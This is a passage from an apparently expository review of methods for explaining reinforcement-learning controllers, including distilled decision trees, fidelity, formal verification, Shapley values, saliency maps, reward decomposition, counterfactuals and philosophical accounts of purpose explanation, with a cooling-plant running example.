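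The team fitted decision trees of increasing depth to 34 networks. From a depth of about nine, the trees reliably matched the networks' fuel economy. Shallower trees varied more, but the team found one of depth three that beat the benchmark, a conventional gear-shifting rule already optimised for fuel economy. On the standard test drive, the network achieved 46.5 miles per gallon, the tree 40.9 and the benchmark 38.8, so the tree kept a little over a quarter of the network's improvement over the benchmark. The tree never left the permitted speed band, whereas the network and the benchmark each did so eight times, within the limit of ten. Because the team chose this tree for its result on the same drive used for training, it might do less well on another drive.

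The tree's tests use two thresholds for car speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives a table with 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. When the driver presses the pedal no more than halfway, it comes down to this:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Up to 20 km/h | 20 to 40 km/h | Above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | Gear 2 | Gear 6 | Gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | Gear 3 | Gear 3 | Gear 8 |
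| Above 3,667 | Gear 3 | Gear 3 | Gear 5 |

Laflamme and colleagues noticed the gear 5 in the corner of the table. A car moving fast with a light foot on the pedal has no obvious reason to shift down from eighth, but during the test drive the table's rules made it do so, while the network and the benchmark both stayed in eighth. The engineers could change the entry to 8 and rerun the simulation, though they do not report doing so. The full table also never selects first gear, so the car pulls away in second, which an engineer would at least want to ask about.

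This is a real example of someone finding a suspicious decision by reading a learned rule. The network had not made this mistake. Copying its policy into the table introduced it, so the engineers learned about the table rather than the network.

A more serious weakness is that both the network and the tree change gear far more often than the benchmark, because the reward ignored comfort and wear. This is harder to see because no single entry looks wrong, and it becomes obvious only on a plot of the gears over a whole drive. On other test drives, trees of depth three generally used more fuel than the networks and varied more, while trees of depth six behaved much like the networks. All of these tests were in simulation.

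### When the copy agrees but fails

To measure fidelity, researchers pick a set of test states and count how often the tree and the network choose the same action:

fidelity = states with the same action ÷ all test states

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, approximated a neural network with decision trees for a task in which a weak car has to rock itself out of a valley. They compared the trees' actions with the network's on a grid of 100 positions by 100 speeds. Agreement rose steadily with tree depth, and from a depth of seven the trees matched or slightly beat the network's score. Agreement on actions predicted the average score better than another measure they tried, the difference between the rewards that the tree and the network collected from the same starting points.

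Measured fidelity depends heavily on the choice of test states. With whole degrees from −20 to 40 °C and whole percentages of load, the cooling plant has 6,161 possible states. Suppose a tree differs from the network only in the 50 states where the temperature is above 35 °C and the load is above 90 per cent. Its fidelity is then 99.2 per cent. On a year of data from a mild climate, it would be 100 per cent. Yet all the disagreements occur when the servers are most likely to overheat. A grid can also understate fidelity by counting disagreements in states that never occur. Dahlin and colleagues suspect that this obscured the link between fidelity and score in their pole-balancing tests.

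A copy can agree with the network almost everywhere and still fail completely, as Bastani and colleagues prove with an example. A corridor has a prize of 29.5 points at its right-hand end, and a side door one step before its left-hand end leads to a prize of 30. The network walks left and goes through the door. One copy always walks left, so it agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, and it gets nothing. Another copy always walks right, so it disagrees with the network almost everywhere but still collects 29.5 points.

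If engineers install the tree itself, as they would the gearbox table, they need to know how much reward it earns and can largely ignore the network. If the network stays in control, the tree explains it only where the two agree. A small tree drops rare cases first, so an auditor looking for rare faults has to be especially careful. It helps to have a program list the states where the tree and the network disagree, and to treat the network's behaviour there as unexplained.

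### Trees that nobody can read

A full tree of depth ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Following one decision takes at most ten tests, but few people could read all the branches and keep the overall policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER on these grounds, arguing that a computer can always list the tests behind an action but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The perfect Pong tree has 385 leaves, and the one for the running robot has nearly 4,900. An operator can use these trees to explain individual decisions, but someone trying to learn the policy would get very little from them.

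The tree size needed varies greatly from task to task. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves were enough for near-perfect play on CartPole, but that at least 64 were needed when the pole starts hanging down. They printed a 29-leaf tree for the harder task and conceded that it might be too large to interpret completely, though parts of it made sense. The branches for a cart on the far left mirrored those for a cart on the far right, as they should in a symmetrical problem, although nothing in the training required it. If they had not matched, an auditor would have had a reason to look closer.

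A tree is also hard to learn from if its inputs mean little to a person. Dahlin and colleagues used trees to copy a network that drives a racing car from images of 96 by 96 pixels. Trees of depth 16 matched the network on single tracks, and a tree of depth 20 matched it on three tracks together, agreeing with more than 99 per cent of its actions. But each test in these trees checks whether one of 9,216 pixels is darker than some shade of grey, so a person can follow all 20 tests without learning anything about driving. The Pong trees avoided this problem because someone had already turned the image into positions and speeds. Concept bottlenecks aim for the same result by making a network output named concepts before it chooses an action.

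### What a proof can establish

A tree too large for a person to read may still be simple enough for a computer to check completely. In formal verification, an engineer states a property precisely, and a program either proves that it holds in every case it covers or produces a counterexample. For the cooling tree, a program could immediately prove that at least one chiller runs whenever it is 8 °C or warmer. Proving that the server room never overheats would also require a mathematical model of how the building gains and loses heat.

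Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node decision tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The tree had earned the maximum score over 50 test games. They wrote the tree and the ball's movement as linear inequalities, then used a solver to search for any starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the paddle would miss the ball. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and let it past.

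The team repaired the tree by adding one test at the top that chose a safer action in that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

This result strongly supports the argument about checking, because the analysis found a fault that testing had missed. However, the solver would have found the same fault in a tree that nobody understood, and the researchers needed to read the tree only to repair it. Trees are also much faster to analyse than networks. For the full Pong game, the team measured how far the readings could shift before the controller changed its action. This took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for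 each of four states, and the program had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A proof covers only the stated property and holds only for the model of the system it uses. The team could not prove that the tree for the full game never loses, because they had no equations for how that game behaves. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they used a simplified description of the motion to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps.

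They also wanted to show that a cart-and-pole controller was stable, meaning that it brings the pole back to rest after a small disturbance. The network and the tree copied from it both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. The researchers had to copy a new tree from a conventional controller designed for stability, and they proved that this tree was stable under small disturbances.

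## How are the actions of an opaque controller explained?

If every decision tree small enough to read performs too poorly to replace the network, engineers have to rely on post hoc explanations. They can use different methods to answer different questions about a decision, as the cooling plant example shows. At eight o'clock, it is 18 °C outside, the load is 60 per cent, and the controller starts one chiller.

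| Method | Question | Possible answer at eight o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which readings mattered most? | The temperature, then the load |
| Reward decomposition | What did the controller stand to gain and lose? | Less risk of overheating, but a higher energy bill |
| Alternative action | What would have happened otherwise? | With free cooling, a one-in-four chance of overheating at nine |
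| Alternative state | What would have led to a different action? | A load under 40 per cent |

All four answers can be true at once, but none can replace another. For example, a technician worried about the electricity bill gains little from hearing that the temperature mattered most.

### Which readings mattered

The simplest form of input attribution measures sensitivity. Software changes one reading slightly, holds the others constant and records how much the network's output changes. The result is easy to misread because it concerns only small changes. On a 35 °C afternoon, one more degree would not alter the controller's choice, so the sensitivity to temperature is close to zero, even though the chillers are running because of the heat.

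Shapley values avoid this problem by comparing each reading with typical readings. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the readings. To "hide" a reading, software fills in values from other hours and averages the network's output. Suppose this gives the following results at eight o'clock:

| Readings the network receives | Probability of starting one chiller |
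|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Temperature only | 50% |
| Load only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

Temperature adds 20 points if the software reveals it first and 50 if the load comes first, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The load adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages 25. The two values add up to 60 points, exactly the gap between the typical output and the output at eight o'clock. With twenty readings, there are over a million combinations of revealed and hidden readings, so programs like SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimate the values rather than computing them exactly.

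The explanation depends on which hours supply the fill-in values. A temperature of 18 °C is warm compared with January hours, so it counts towards starting a chiller, but it is cool compared with July hours and may count against starting one. Both explanations are correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing which hours were used.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used both measures on a neural network that controls a tool factory's compressed air. The network receives the tank pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds and the current output of each compressor. In a simulation using one day of recorded demand, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower.

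The team first set up situations by hand, holding the pressure at each of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the controller raised its output as demand grew. The output rose smoothly with one compressor and in steps with three, as extra machines came on. This is closer to a test than an explanation, but an engineer can understand the result without deciding what it means for a reading to "matter".

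The two attribution measures mostly agreed. Both ranked pressure first for every version of the fully trained controller, and the forecast for the next few seconds usually came second. But in one version with three compressors, the Shapley values ranked the current output of one compressor above that forecast, while the sensitivities ranked it below. Both rankings may be right, since the two methods measure different things, but they give conflicting answers to an engineer who wants to know which input matters more.

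Bezold and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for a controller that had barely begun training. The output of one compressor now ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. But a barely trained network may depend most on that compressor's output, in which case the attribution correctly described a bad policy. An auditor who believes attributions only when they make physical sense cannot use them to discover that a controller has learned something senseless.

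### What heat maps can support

When a controller's input is an image, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. One method blurs a small patch, measures how much the network's output changes, and colours the patch accordingly. Other methods erase whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Saulières counted 54 works that explain an action by the importance of the controller's inputs, and 32 of them use saliency maps.

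Researchers often go beyond what a saliency map shows and infer what the agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this.

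Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind by changing the state of a game instead of the pixels. The first was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The heat map was bright around a gap in the wall, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim through such gaps. If they do, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. When the researchers moved the whole wall sideways, the gap became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

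The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, might be using the displayed score as a guide, because the score was often as bright in the heat maps as the player's character. Altering the displayed score made the agent play worse, often because it died early. But the heat maps looked much the same whether the alteration did a lot of harm or a little. The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since these seemed to be brighter. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

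The evidence comes from only two games and one kind of agent, though three different ways of making the maps led to similar results in Amidar. The maps correctly showed how the output changes when pixels change. The errors came from taking bright pixels as evidence that the agent "aims" for something or "avoids" it. For the score, the map even pointed to a real dependence that few people would have guessed. This fits the paper's advice to use saliency maps to find ideas worth testing, not as explanations.

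### Testing an attribution

Jagtap proposes a similar use for attribution in high-speed flow control, where a policy adjusts jets of air using readings from a few pressure sensors. If the sensors with the highest attributions are near the base of the shock wave, the policy is probably responding to the disturbance it is meant to control. If they are where the flow carries no useful information, the policy may be exploiting an error in the simulator.

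An attribution can point to a sensible location without showing what the controller uses, so Jagtap also proposes a test of faithfulness. Removing the sensors that the attribution marks as important should make control worse, and removing those it marks as irrelevant should not. Engineers could also shift the timing of the jets, or change the flight speed slightly, to see whether the policy responds to the shock itself or just to a signal that usually moves with it. Jagtap reports no results from these tests.

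The removal test can also mislead. A disconnected sensor may read zero, a value that never occurred in training, and control may get worse for that reason alone. Blurring part of a screen can cause the same problem. Substituting a reading from another moment avoids extreme values, but that reading may contradict the other sensors. If two neighbouring sensors give almost the same reading, removing just one may have little effect, even though the controller normally uses both.

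Feedback complicates the test further, because one changed action alters every later reading. It therefore makes sense to run the test in two ways, which can give different results for the same sensor. Checking whether the next action changes shows whether the network used the sensor for that decision. Running the plant for a whole day shows whether the sensor matters to performance.

### What the controller stood to gain or lose

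Attribution leaves out consequences. Reward decomposition puts them at the centre by splitting the value of each action into parts, one for each kind of reward. For the cooling plant:

Q(s, a) = Q_energy(s, a) + Q_overheating(s, a) + Q_wear(s, a)

Suppose that on a cool evening, with simpler penalties than in the morning example, the parts are as follows.

| | Energy | Overheating | Wear | Total |
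|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cooling | −2 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| One chiller | −6 | −1 | −1 | −8 |
| Advantage of free cooling | +4 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

Free cooling scores 3 points higher overall. It gains 4 on energy and 1 on wear, and loses 2 on overheating. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, calls the bottom row a reward difference explanation. Some controllers have ten or more kinds of reward, which would make this row tedious to read, so the paper also defines a shorter version that keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the 4 points for energy exceed the 2 for overheating without the point for wear, so the shorter explanation is that free cooling saves enough energy to justify a higher risk of overheating.

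The same method explains the eight o'clock decision. Compared with free cooling, starting one chiller gains 9 points on overheating and loses 3 on energy and 0.2 on wear, which accounts for its lead of 5.8. A technician who suspected a mistake can now see that the extra energy is used to reduce the risk of overheating. They can also dispute a specific estimate, for example by arguing that the chance of overheating at nine o'clock is far below one in four.

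The parts make sense together only if they all describe the same future. To update its estimates, the learning algorithm has to assume what the controller will do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the action with the best total for every part. An earlier method, HRA, uses whichever next action is best for each part separately. At the cooling plant, HRA would estimate the energy part as if the plant used free cooling from nine o'clock, and the overheating part as if it ran two chillers, so their sum would describe a plant that does both at once. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their method arrives at the correct parts when a table stores the values, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

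In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Trained with HRA, it reached the square next to the treasure and then walked into a wall until the game ended. Its separate estimates for each type of reward showed that it expected more from every other move than from taking the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, whereas the estimates for the other moves included both the treasure and some gold it could still collect. The agent never went for the gold because the estimates for each type of reward were based on different next moves.

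The numbers in this case were false predictions, but they faithfully explained the agent's moves because the agent chose those moves using their sum. Someone looking for the fault would find it in these numbers, though they would mislead anyone who wants to know what will happen.

Reward decomposition works only if the reward divides into parts that people understand, and engineers usually have to set up the division before training. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the method to many actor-critic algorithms and used the parts to diagnose problems while designing agents. In these algorithms, one network chooses the actions and another estimates their value. The explanation comes from the second network. Training pushes the first network towards actions that the second rates highly, but nothing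 guarantees that the two agree in every state.

Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the controller unchanged and train a separate predictor for each source of reward. If a user asks why a robot did not take the shorter route, the system might answer that the route passes close to the stairs. The predictors learn from the robot's own experience but do not affect its decisions. Each prediction assumes that the robot will head for the predictor's source of reward, even if that source is dangerous. The predictor for the stairs therefore estimates how easily the robot could reach them, not how likely it is to fall. This estimate is useful as a warning, but the robot did not use it when choosing to avoid the stairs.

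### What would have happened otherwise

A technician may want to know what free cooling would have done. If the plant has a simulator, engineers can run it twice from the same starting point, once with the controller's action and once with free cooling, and compare the results.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *TalkToAgent*, which explains a controller's actions in answer to questions in ordinary language. They tested it on a controller that runs two pumps to hold the water in two tanks at set levels, with two more tanks feeding into them. A user can ask what would have happened if a pump had stayed at a different voltage for some time, or if a simple on-off rule had controlled the pumps instead. A language model writes the program for the on-off rule, and a second model checks that the program does what the user asked.

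Users can also ask for something vaguer, such as a more "conservative" or more "aggressive" controller. A language model converts the word into a number α, and the system adjusts the controller's actions step by step:

new action = last new action + α × (controller's action − last new action)

Suppose the controller raises a pump from 4 volts to 8 and keeps it there. With α at 0.5, the conservative version goes to 6, 7 and 7.5 volts. With α at 1.5, the aggressive version goes to 10, 7 and 8.5, overshooting and then correcting. An engineer who wanted a faster response would probably not overshoot like this. Even a mediocre controller may look good next to such an alternative, so the user needs to see exactly what the system compared it with.

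The answer also depends on the simulator, which is often the one the controller learned in. If that simulator underestimates how fast a server room warms up, the controller will start its chillers too late, and the simulated comparison will make waiting look like the right choice. People could find this error only by checking records from the real plant.

### What would have had to be different

Another kind of counterfactual keeps the controller the same and changes the situation. This is easy when the controller reads only the load and the temperature. Software lowers the load until the controller switches to free cooling, and reports that this happens at 40 per cent load. It could instead have lowered the temperature, or lowered both by less, so each decision has many correct explanations of this kind. The most useful explanation usually describes a change the person could have made, such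 as reducing the load by moving some of the computing to another building.

When the agent's input is an image, software has to generate a whole new image in which the agent would act differently. Saulières found only five works on such alternative states and reproduces one method's failure. An agent playing Ms Pac-Man had moved right, and the method generated a screen on which it was supposed to move left, but Ms Pac-Man was missing from that screen. A network may well output "left" for such an image, but a person can't learn from it when the agent would turn left in a real game. A later method, given the same case, kept Ms Pac-Man partly visible and put her in a safe part of the maze.

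Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate alternative states in another way. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The researchers added a reverse world model, which works backwards from a result and an action to the state that came before. They trained it on the agent's own experience, played in reverse order. An explanation takes three steps:

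1. A person names the action they expected.
2. The world model predicts the state to which that action would have led.
3. The reverse world model generates an earlier state from which the action would lead there.

The researchers used this method on agents that made coffee from fictional recipes in a small grid world. Each agent had trained in a kitchen that never changed, so it failed when someone moved or removed an object. The generated pictures show a kitchen in which the agent would have succeeded, for example with a missing object back in place. People who saw the pictures were better at working out what had changed.

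This method has a gap because the reverse model learns which states usually come before a result without using the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The policy influences the model only indirectly, because the agent's own choices produced most of the training data. Agents also try things out during training, so the model can learn that an action came before a result even if the finished agent would never choose that action there. A simple check would be to give the generated state to the finished agent and see whether it takes the expected action, but Singh and colleagues do not report doing this. They do note that the reverse model depends on what the agent encountered in training, so it is least reliable in unusual situations, when an operator is most likely to want an explanation.

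### Explanations in words

The output of these methods is mostly numbers, charts and pictures, and several groups now use language models to turn it into sentences. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, first copy the controller into fuzzy rules, which can apply partly instead of just being true or false. Two such rules for the speed of a cooling fan, as a percentage of its maximum, might be:

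- If it is cool outside, speed = 20 + half the load.
- If it is warm outside, speed = 40 + half the load.

At a load of 60 per cent, the first rule gives a fan speed of 50 per cent and the second gives 70 per cent. If 12 °C counts as 0.7 cool and 0.3 warm, the fan runs at 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 56 per cent. The rules can cover everything the controller does or only its behaviour near one state.

To explain a single decision, the software fits the rules to the controller's actions near the state where it was made, then adjusts them slightly to fit the controller's behaviour more widely. Finally, it simulates the plant under the rules and under the real controller, and adjusts the rules again to bring the two runs closer together. This last step limits the build-up of small errors, a problem that copied decision trees also have, but it requires equations for how the plant behaves.

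A language model then chooses the kind of explanation that suits the user's question and writes a report based on the rules. The rules may not match the controller, and the report may not match the rules. Engineers can measure the first mismatch by comparing the actions the rules give with the controller's actions, as they would for a decision tree. Someone has to compare the report with the rules to find the second, so the system should show users both.

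Kim and colleagues instead measured how often their system chose the right method for answering a question, whether Shapley values, a breakdown of the reward or an alternative action. With the language model GPT-4.1, it chose correctly 96.7 per cent of the time. An operator needs the system to choose the right method, but a system that always does so can still describe the result wrongly.

The language model that writes the explanations in *TalkToAgent* also receives background knowledge about the tanks, so that it can relate the results to the process. This makes the explanations more useful to an engineer but harder to trust. A model with background knowledge of pumps and tanks could produce a convincing reason for almost any sensible action, even if the controller had chosen it for a different reason. A researcher could test for this by giving the model results from a barely trained controller,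 like the one in the compressed-air study, without disclosing the lack of training. If the model still describes a sound strategy, the explanation comes from the background knowledge, not the controller.

Some driving models output a written reason with each action, and these reasons need a different test. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, researchers can remove the pedestrian from the recorded scene and run the model again. If the model no longer brakes, the pedestrian affected the decision. If it brakes exactly as before, the pedestrian was at best one of several reasons, and researchers have to keep removing things from the scene until the braking changes.

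## Does knowing a controller's structure tell you why it acts?

Researchers have to test a driving model's stated reason for braking because they can't read the model itself. A decision tree needs no such test because its whole rule is readable. But a reader may still not know why the controller acts, because "why" can mean several things. Take the first branch of the cooling tree, which uses free cooling below 8 °C, on a morning when it is 5 °C outside.

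| Question | Answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which condition led to the action? | The temperature was below 8 °C | The tree |
| What is the action for? | Saving energy, or perhaps sparing the chillers | The engineers' aims |
| Why did training produce this rule? | It scored well under a certain reward, in certain weather | The training records |
| What would have changed the action? | A temperature of 8 °C or more | The tree |

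The tree also shows that the load made no difference, because this branch doesn't test it. The tree doesn't show what free cooling is for or how the rule came about.

The tree doesn't show why the threshold is 8 °C. Perhaps the fans are no longer enough at that temperature. The threshold could also be arbitrary, if the weather record had no hours just above 8 °C and so couldn't be used to choose between 8 °C and a slightly higher value. Or it may be a compromise between quiet and busy hours, because a tree with three leaves has no room for a separate threshold for each. An engineer who wants to raise the threshold to 10 °C needs to know which explanation is right.

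A *purpose explanation*, which philosophers call teleological, explains an action by the goal it serves. You cannot always work out the purpose from the rule.

### One tree, two rewards

Suppose two teams train controllers for identical plants. Both subtract 40 points from the controller's score for each hour of overheating. One team wants to save energy, so it also subtracts 1 point for an hour of free cooling, 4 for an hour with one chiller running and 7 for an hour with two. The other team wants the chillers to last, so it ignores energy and subtracts 2 points for each hour that each chiller runs.

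To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats every hour separately. Below 8 °C, the room never overheats. In warmer weather with a load under 60 per cent, free cooling overheats the room half the time, and the chillers prevent this. In warmer weather with a higher load, free cooling always overheats the room, one chiller does so half the time, and two chillers never do. The expected penalties below give the energy team's figure first and the wear team's second.

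| Conditions | Free cooling | One chiller | Two chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 °C | 1 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 7 and 4 |
| 8 °C or more, load under 60% | 21 and 20 | 4 and 2 | 7 and 4 |
| 8 °C or more, load 60% or more | 41 and 40 | 24 and 22 | 7 and 4 |

In each row, the two teams' lowest penalties are in the same column, so both teams end up with the same tree. Nobody could tell from the tree which team had trained it. Watching the plants wouldn't help either, because the two controllers do the same thing in every state.

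Many other rewards would also produce this tree. Doubling every penalty would leave the best policy unchanged, and if all the penalties were zero, every policy would be equally good, including this one. The tree does rule out some rewards, such as one given only for running the chillers as much as possible.

The purpose starts to matter when something changes. Suppose dust clogs the filters, and the fans now use 5 points of energy an hour in free cooling. Running one chiller still uses 4, so the energy team should rewrite the first branch, while the wear team should leave it alone. The installed tree will keep using free cooling in both plants because the fans' energy use isn't one of its inputs. Knowing the purpose therefore helps people judge whether the tree is still right and predict what a newly trained one would do, but it doesn't help them predict what this tree will do.

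The structure of some controllers reveals more about why they act. Google's cooling system chose actions by their predicted energy use, so an engineer could find the goal of reducing energy use in the running software. The cooling tree has no part that represents its goal. Even Google's software would not show whether the company cared more about its electricity bill or its emissions.

### Three ways to predict a machine

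The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do.

A person taking the *physical stance* predicts the machine's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a "pointless and herculean labor" for a working computer. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a flooded machine will not work.

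A person who takes the *design stance* predicts what a system will do by assuming that every part does its job, ignoring what the parts are made of. For example, someone who knows a game-playing program can work out its reply to a move by following the program's instructions. The prediction fails if a part is broken.

A person who takes the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way. This method assumes that the program plays well, so it fails to predict bad moves.

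People can switch between stances as their task changes. At the cooling plant, a mechanic looking for a refrigerant leak takes the physical stance, and an engineer reading the tree takes the design stance. A technician who expects the controller to keep the room cool as cheaply as it can takes the intentional stance. The design stance also involves purposes, since the function of a part is what it is for. An engineer who calls one branch of the tree "the cold-weather rule" already has some idea of what the tree is supposed to do.

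Dennett argued in 1971 that people can predict chess computers by talking as if the machines had beliefs and desires, but he did not claim that they really do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Dennett's method for deciding which desires to attribute to a system is a problem for auditing because it starts with the desires the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Someone playing chess against a program can safely assume that it plays to win. But an auditor can't assume that a system has the desires its engineers intended, because the audit is meant to find out whether training produced something else. People can revise the assumption when a system performs badly, but they have no reason to if a fault has not yet appeared.

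Explaining behaviour by its purpose can add something when one purpose accounts for many different behaviours. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, but "it wants food" does. By this standard, the cooling tree hardly needs a purpose explanation, because three short rules already cover everything it does. A purpose explanation would be more justified for a network that kept a room cool by opening vents, chilling water overnight or moving computing work elsewhere, depending on the circumstances.

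You cannot infer a controller's structure from its purpose, or its purpose from its structure. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of course notes on Dennett, illustrates the first point with Mary, Ruth and Sally. Ruth copies Mary's design and Sally behaves the same way with a different design, but the same beliefs and desires explain what all three do.

### Judging a decision by its reasons

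Critics of post hoc explanations object that they are incomplete and may not match what the network computes. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, replies that such explanations are often enough for people to judge whether a decision was justified. An explanation is usually good enough if it predicts the system's decisions and is brief, typically because it is given in terms of beliefs and goals.

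Zerilli argues that a machine doing a person's job should normally meet the same standard of explanation as a person, especially as human brains are no easier to read than neural networks. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not what happened in the members' brains. Prediction can test the stated reasons, because someone who knows the real reasons for a decision should be able to say what the system would decide in a similar case. Zerilli asks only that explanations of machines predict as well as the explanations people give of their own decisions.

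One of Zerilli's examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. Anyone who knows this can reject the network's decision without seeing its weights. Similarly, a manager who learned that a cooling controller ran a second chiller because Mondays are usually busy could reject that decision when a Monday is a public holiday.

Zerilli also lists cases where this is not enough:

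- The explanation does not predict the system's decisions reliably.
- The system is so simple that people can reasonably expect a full account of how it works. The cooling tree is an example.
- People know the reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. A medical model might link asthma to recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat patients with asthma more aggressively. Someone who knew only about the link could not judge the model's advice.
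- Engineers want to repair, control or improve the system.

These exceptions cover much of what people want from an explained controller. Auditors look for faults so that engineers can repair them. Learners hope to find strategies that are new to people, which are likely to rest on reasons nobody can yet evaluate. Zerilli's argument works best for someone who wants to challenge a single decision by familiar standards.

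It also covers only supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and it assumes that they are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". That assumption seems safe for a cooling controller, but somebody would have to show that it holds for a much more capable agent.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that people can't make a complex system safe without knowing how its parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and that marking the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units inside the network that respond to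 both images and text. This made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict what other labels would do.

Explaining the model by its purpose would have led to the wrong prediction. If its goal is to name the object in a picture, it should call an apple an apple. We can use a system's purpose to predict what it would do if it were competent, but not the particular way it will fail.

In other new conditions, you can predict behavior better from purposes than from mechanisms. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, point out that someone who intends to drive home will take another route there if the usual road is closed. You couldn't predict that from a description of the usual route.

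Both kinds of case can arise at the cooling plant. Suppose a network was trained with occasional chiller breakdowns and has a reading that shows when a chiller has stopped. The explanation "It keeps the room cool" correctly predicts that the network will start the other chiller when one stops. Suppose instead that the fans fail on a cold night at the plant run by the tree. The same explanation predicts that the tree will start a chiller. But the tree has no reading for the fans, so it will continue free cooling until the temperature reaches 8 °C, which only someone who has read the tree would expect.

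Large networks are much harder to read than the cooling tree. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah's team studied the part of an image network that detects curves. This part has about 50,000 parameters in five layers, but the team could describe how it works in a few sentences. One member then set the weights of a copy by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the team understood that part, though it is a small part of a network that only classifies images. Kästner and Crook accept that such work is slow and expensive, and see it as a complement to the quicker methods.

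### Why one kind of explanation is not enough

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that different kinds of explanation can't replace one another because they help people change different things. The argument borrows from the philosophy of science the idea that X causes Y if changing X would change Y, or change how likely Y is. Each explanation includes only some causes, so the right choice depends on what the person wants to change.

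Yao distinguishes four kinds of explanation. Diagnostic explanations describe a model's inner mechanism, and explications make its output understandable. Expectation explanations give stable generalisations about what the model does, and role explanations justify its use by referring to its place among the people it affects.

The answers to the four questions about the cooling tree also lead to different actions. A technician who knows that a low temperature triggered free cooling can check the thermometer. A technician who knows what would have changed the action can predict when the chillers will start. An engineer who knows how training produced the rule can correct the reward and train again. A manager who knows what the rule is for can decide whether the plant still needs it.

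Not every explanation is adequate. Yao treats an explanation's accuracy and the understanding it gives people as separate qualities, which researchers should evaluate separately. For example, physics teachers start with Newton's laws, which are not strictly true, because they help students understand. The distinction also matters for experiments that ask people which explanations they like.

### How people rate purpose explanations

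Gyevnar and colleagues made short animated videos of 14 driving situations seen from above, such as a car turning right at a corner and stopping for pedestrians. They showed seven of the videos to each of 54 people, who also learned where the car was going. For each video, the writers had to do four things:

1. Describe what the car did.
2. Explain why it took these actions instead of others to reach its goal.
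3. Explain how the situation influenced it.
4. Describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

The researchers discarded the plain descriptions and asked 382 other people to rate the remaining 986 texts. Each person saw one video and rated 13 texts about it. They rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each text was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. They also rated how much each text concerned the car's goals, the other road users or the road.

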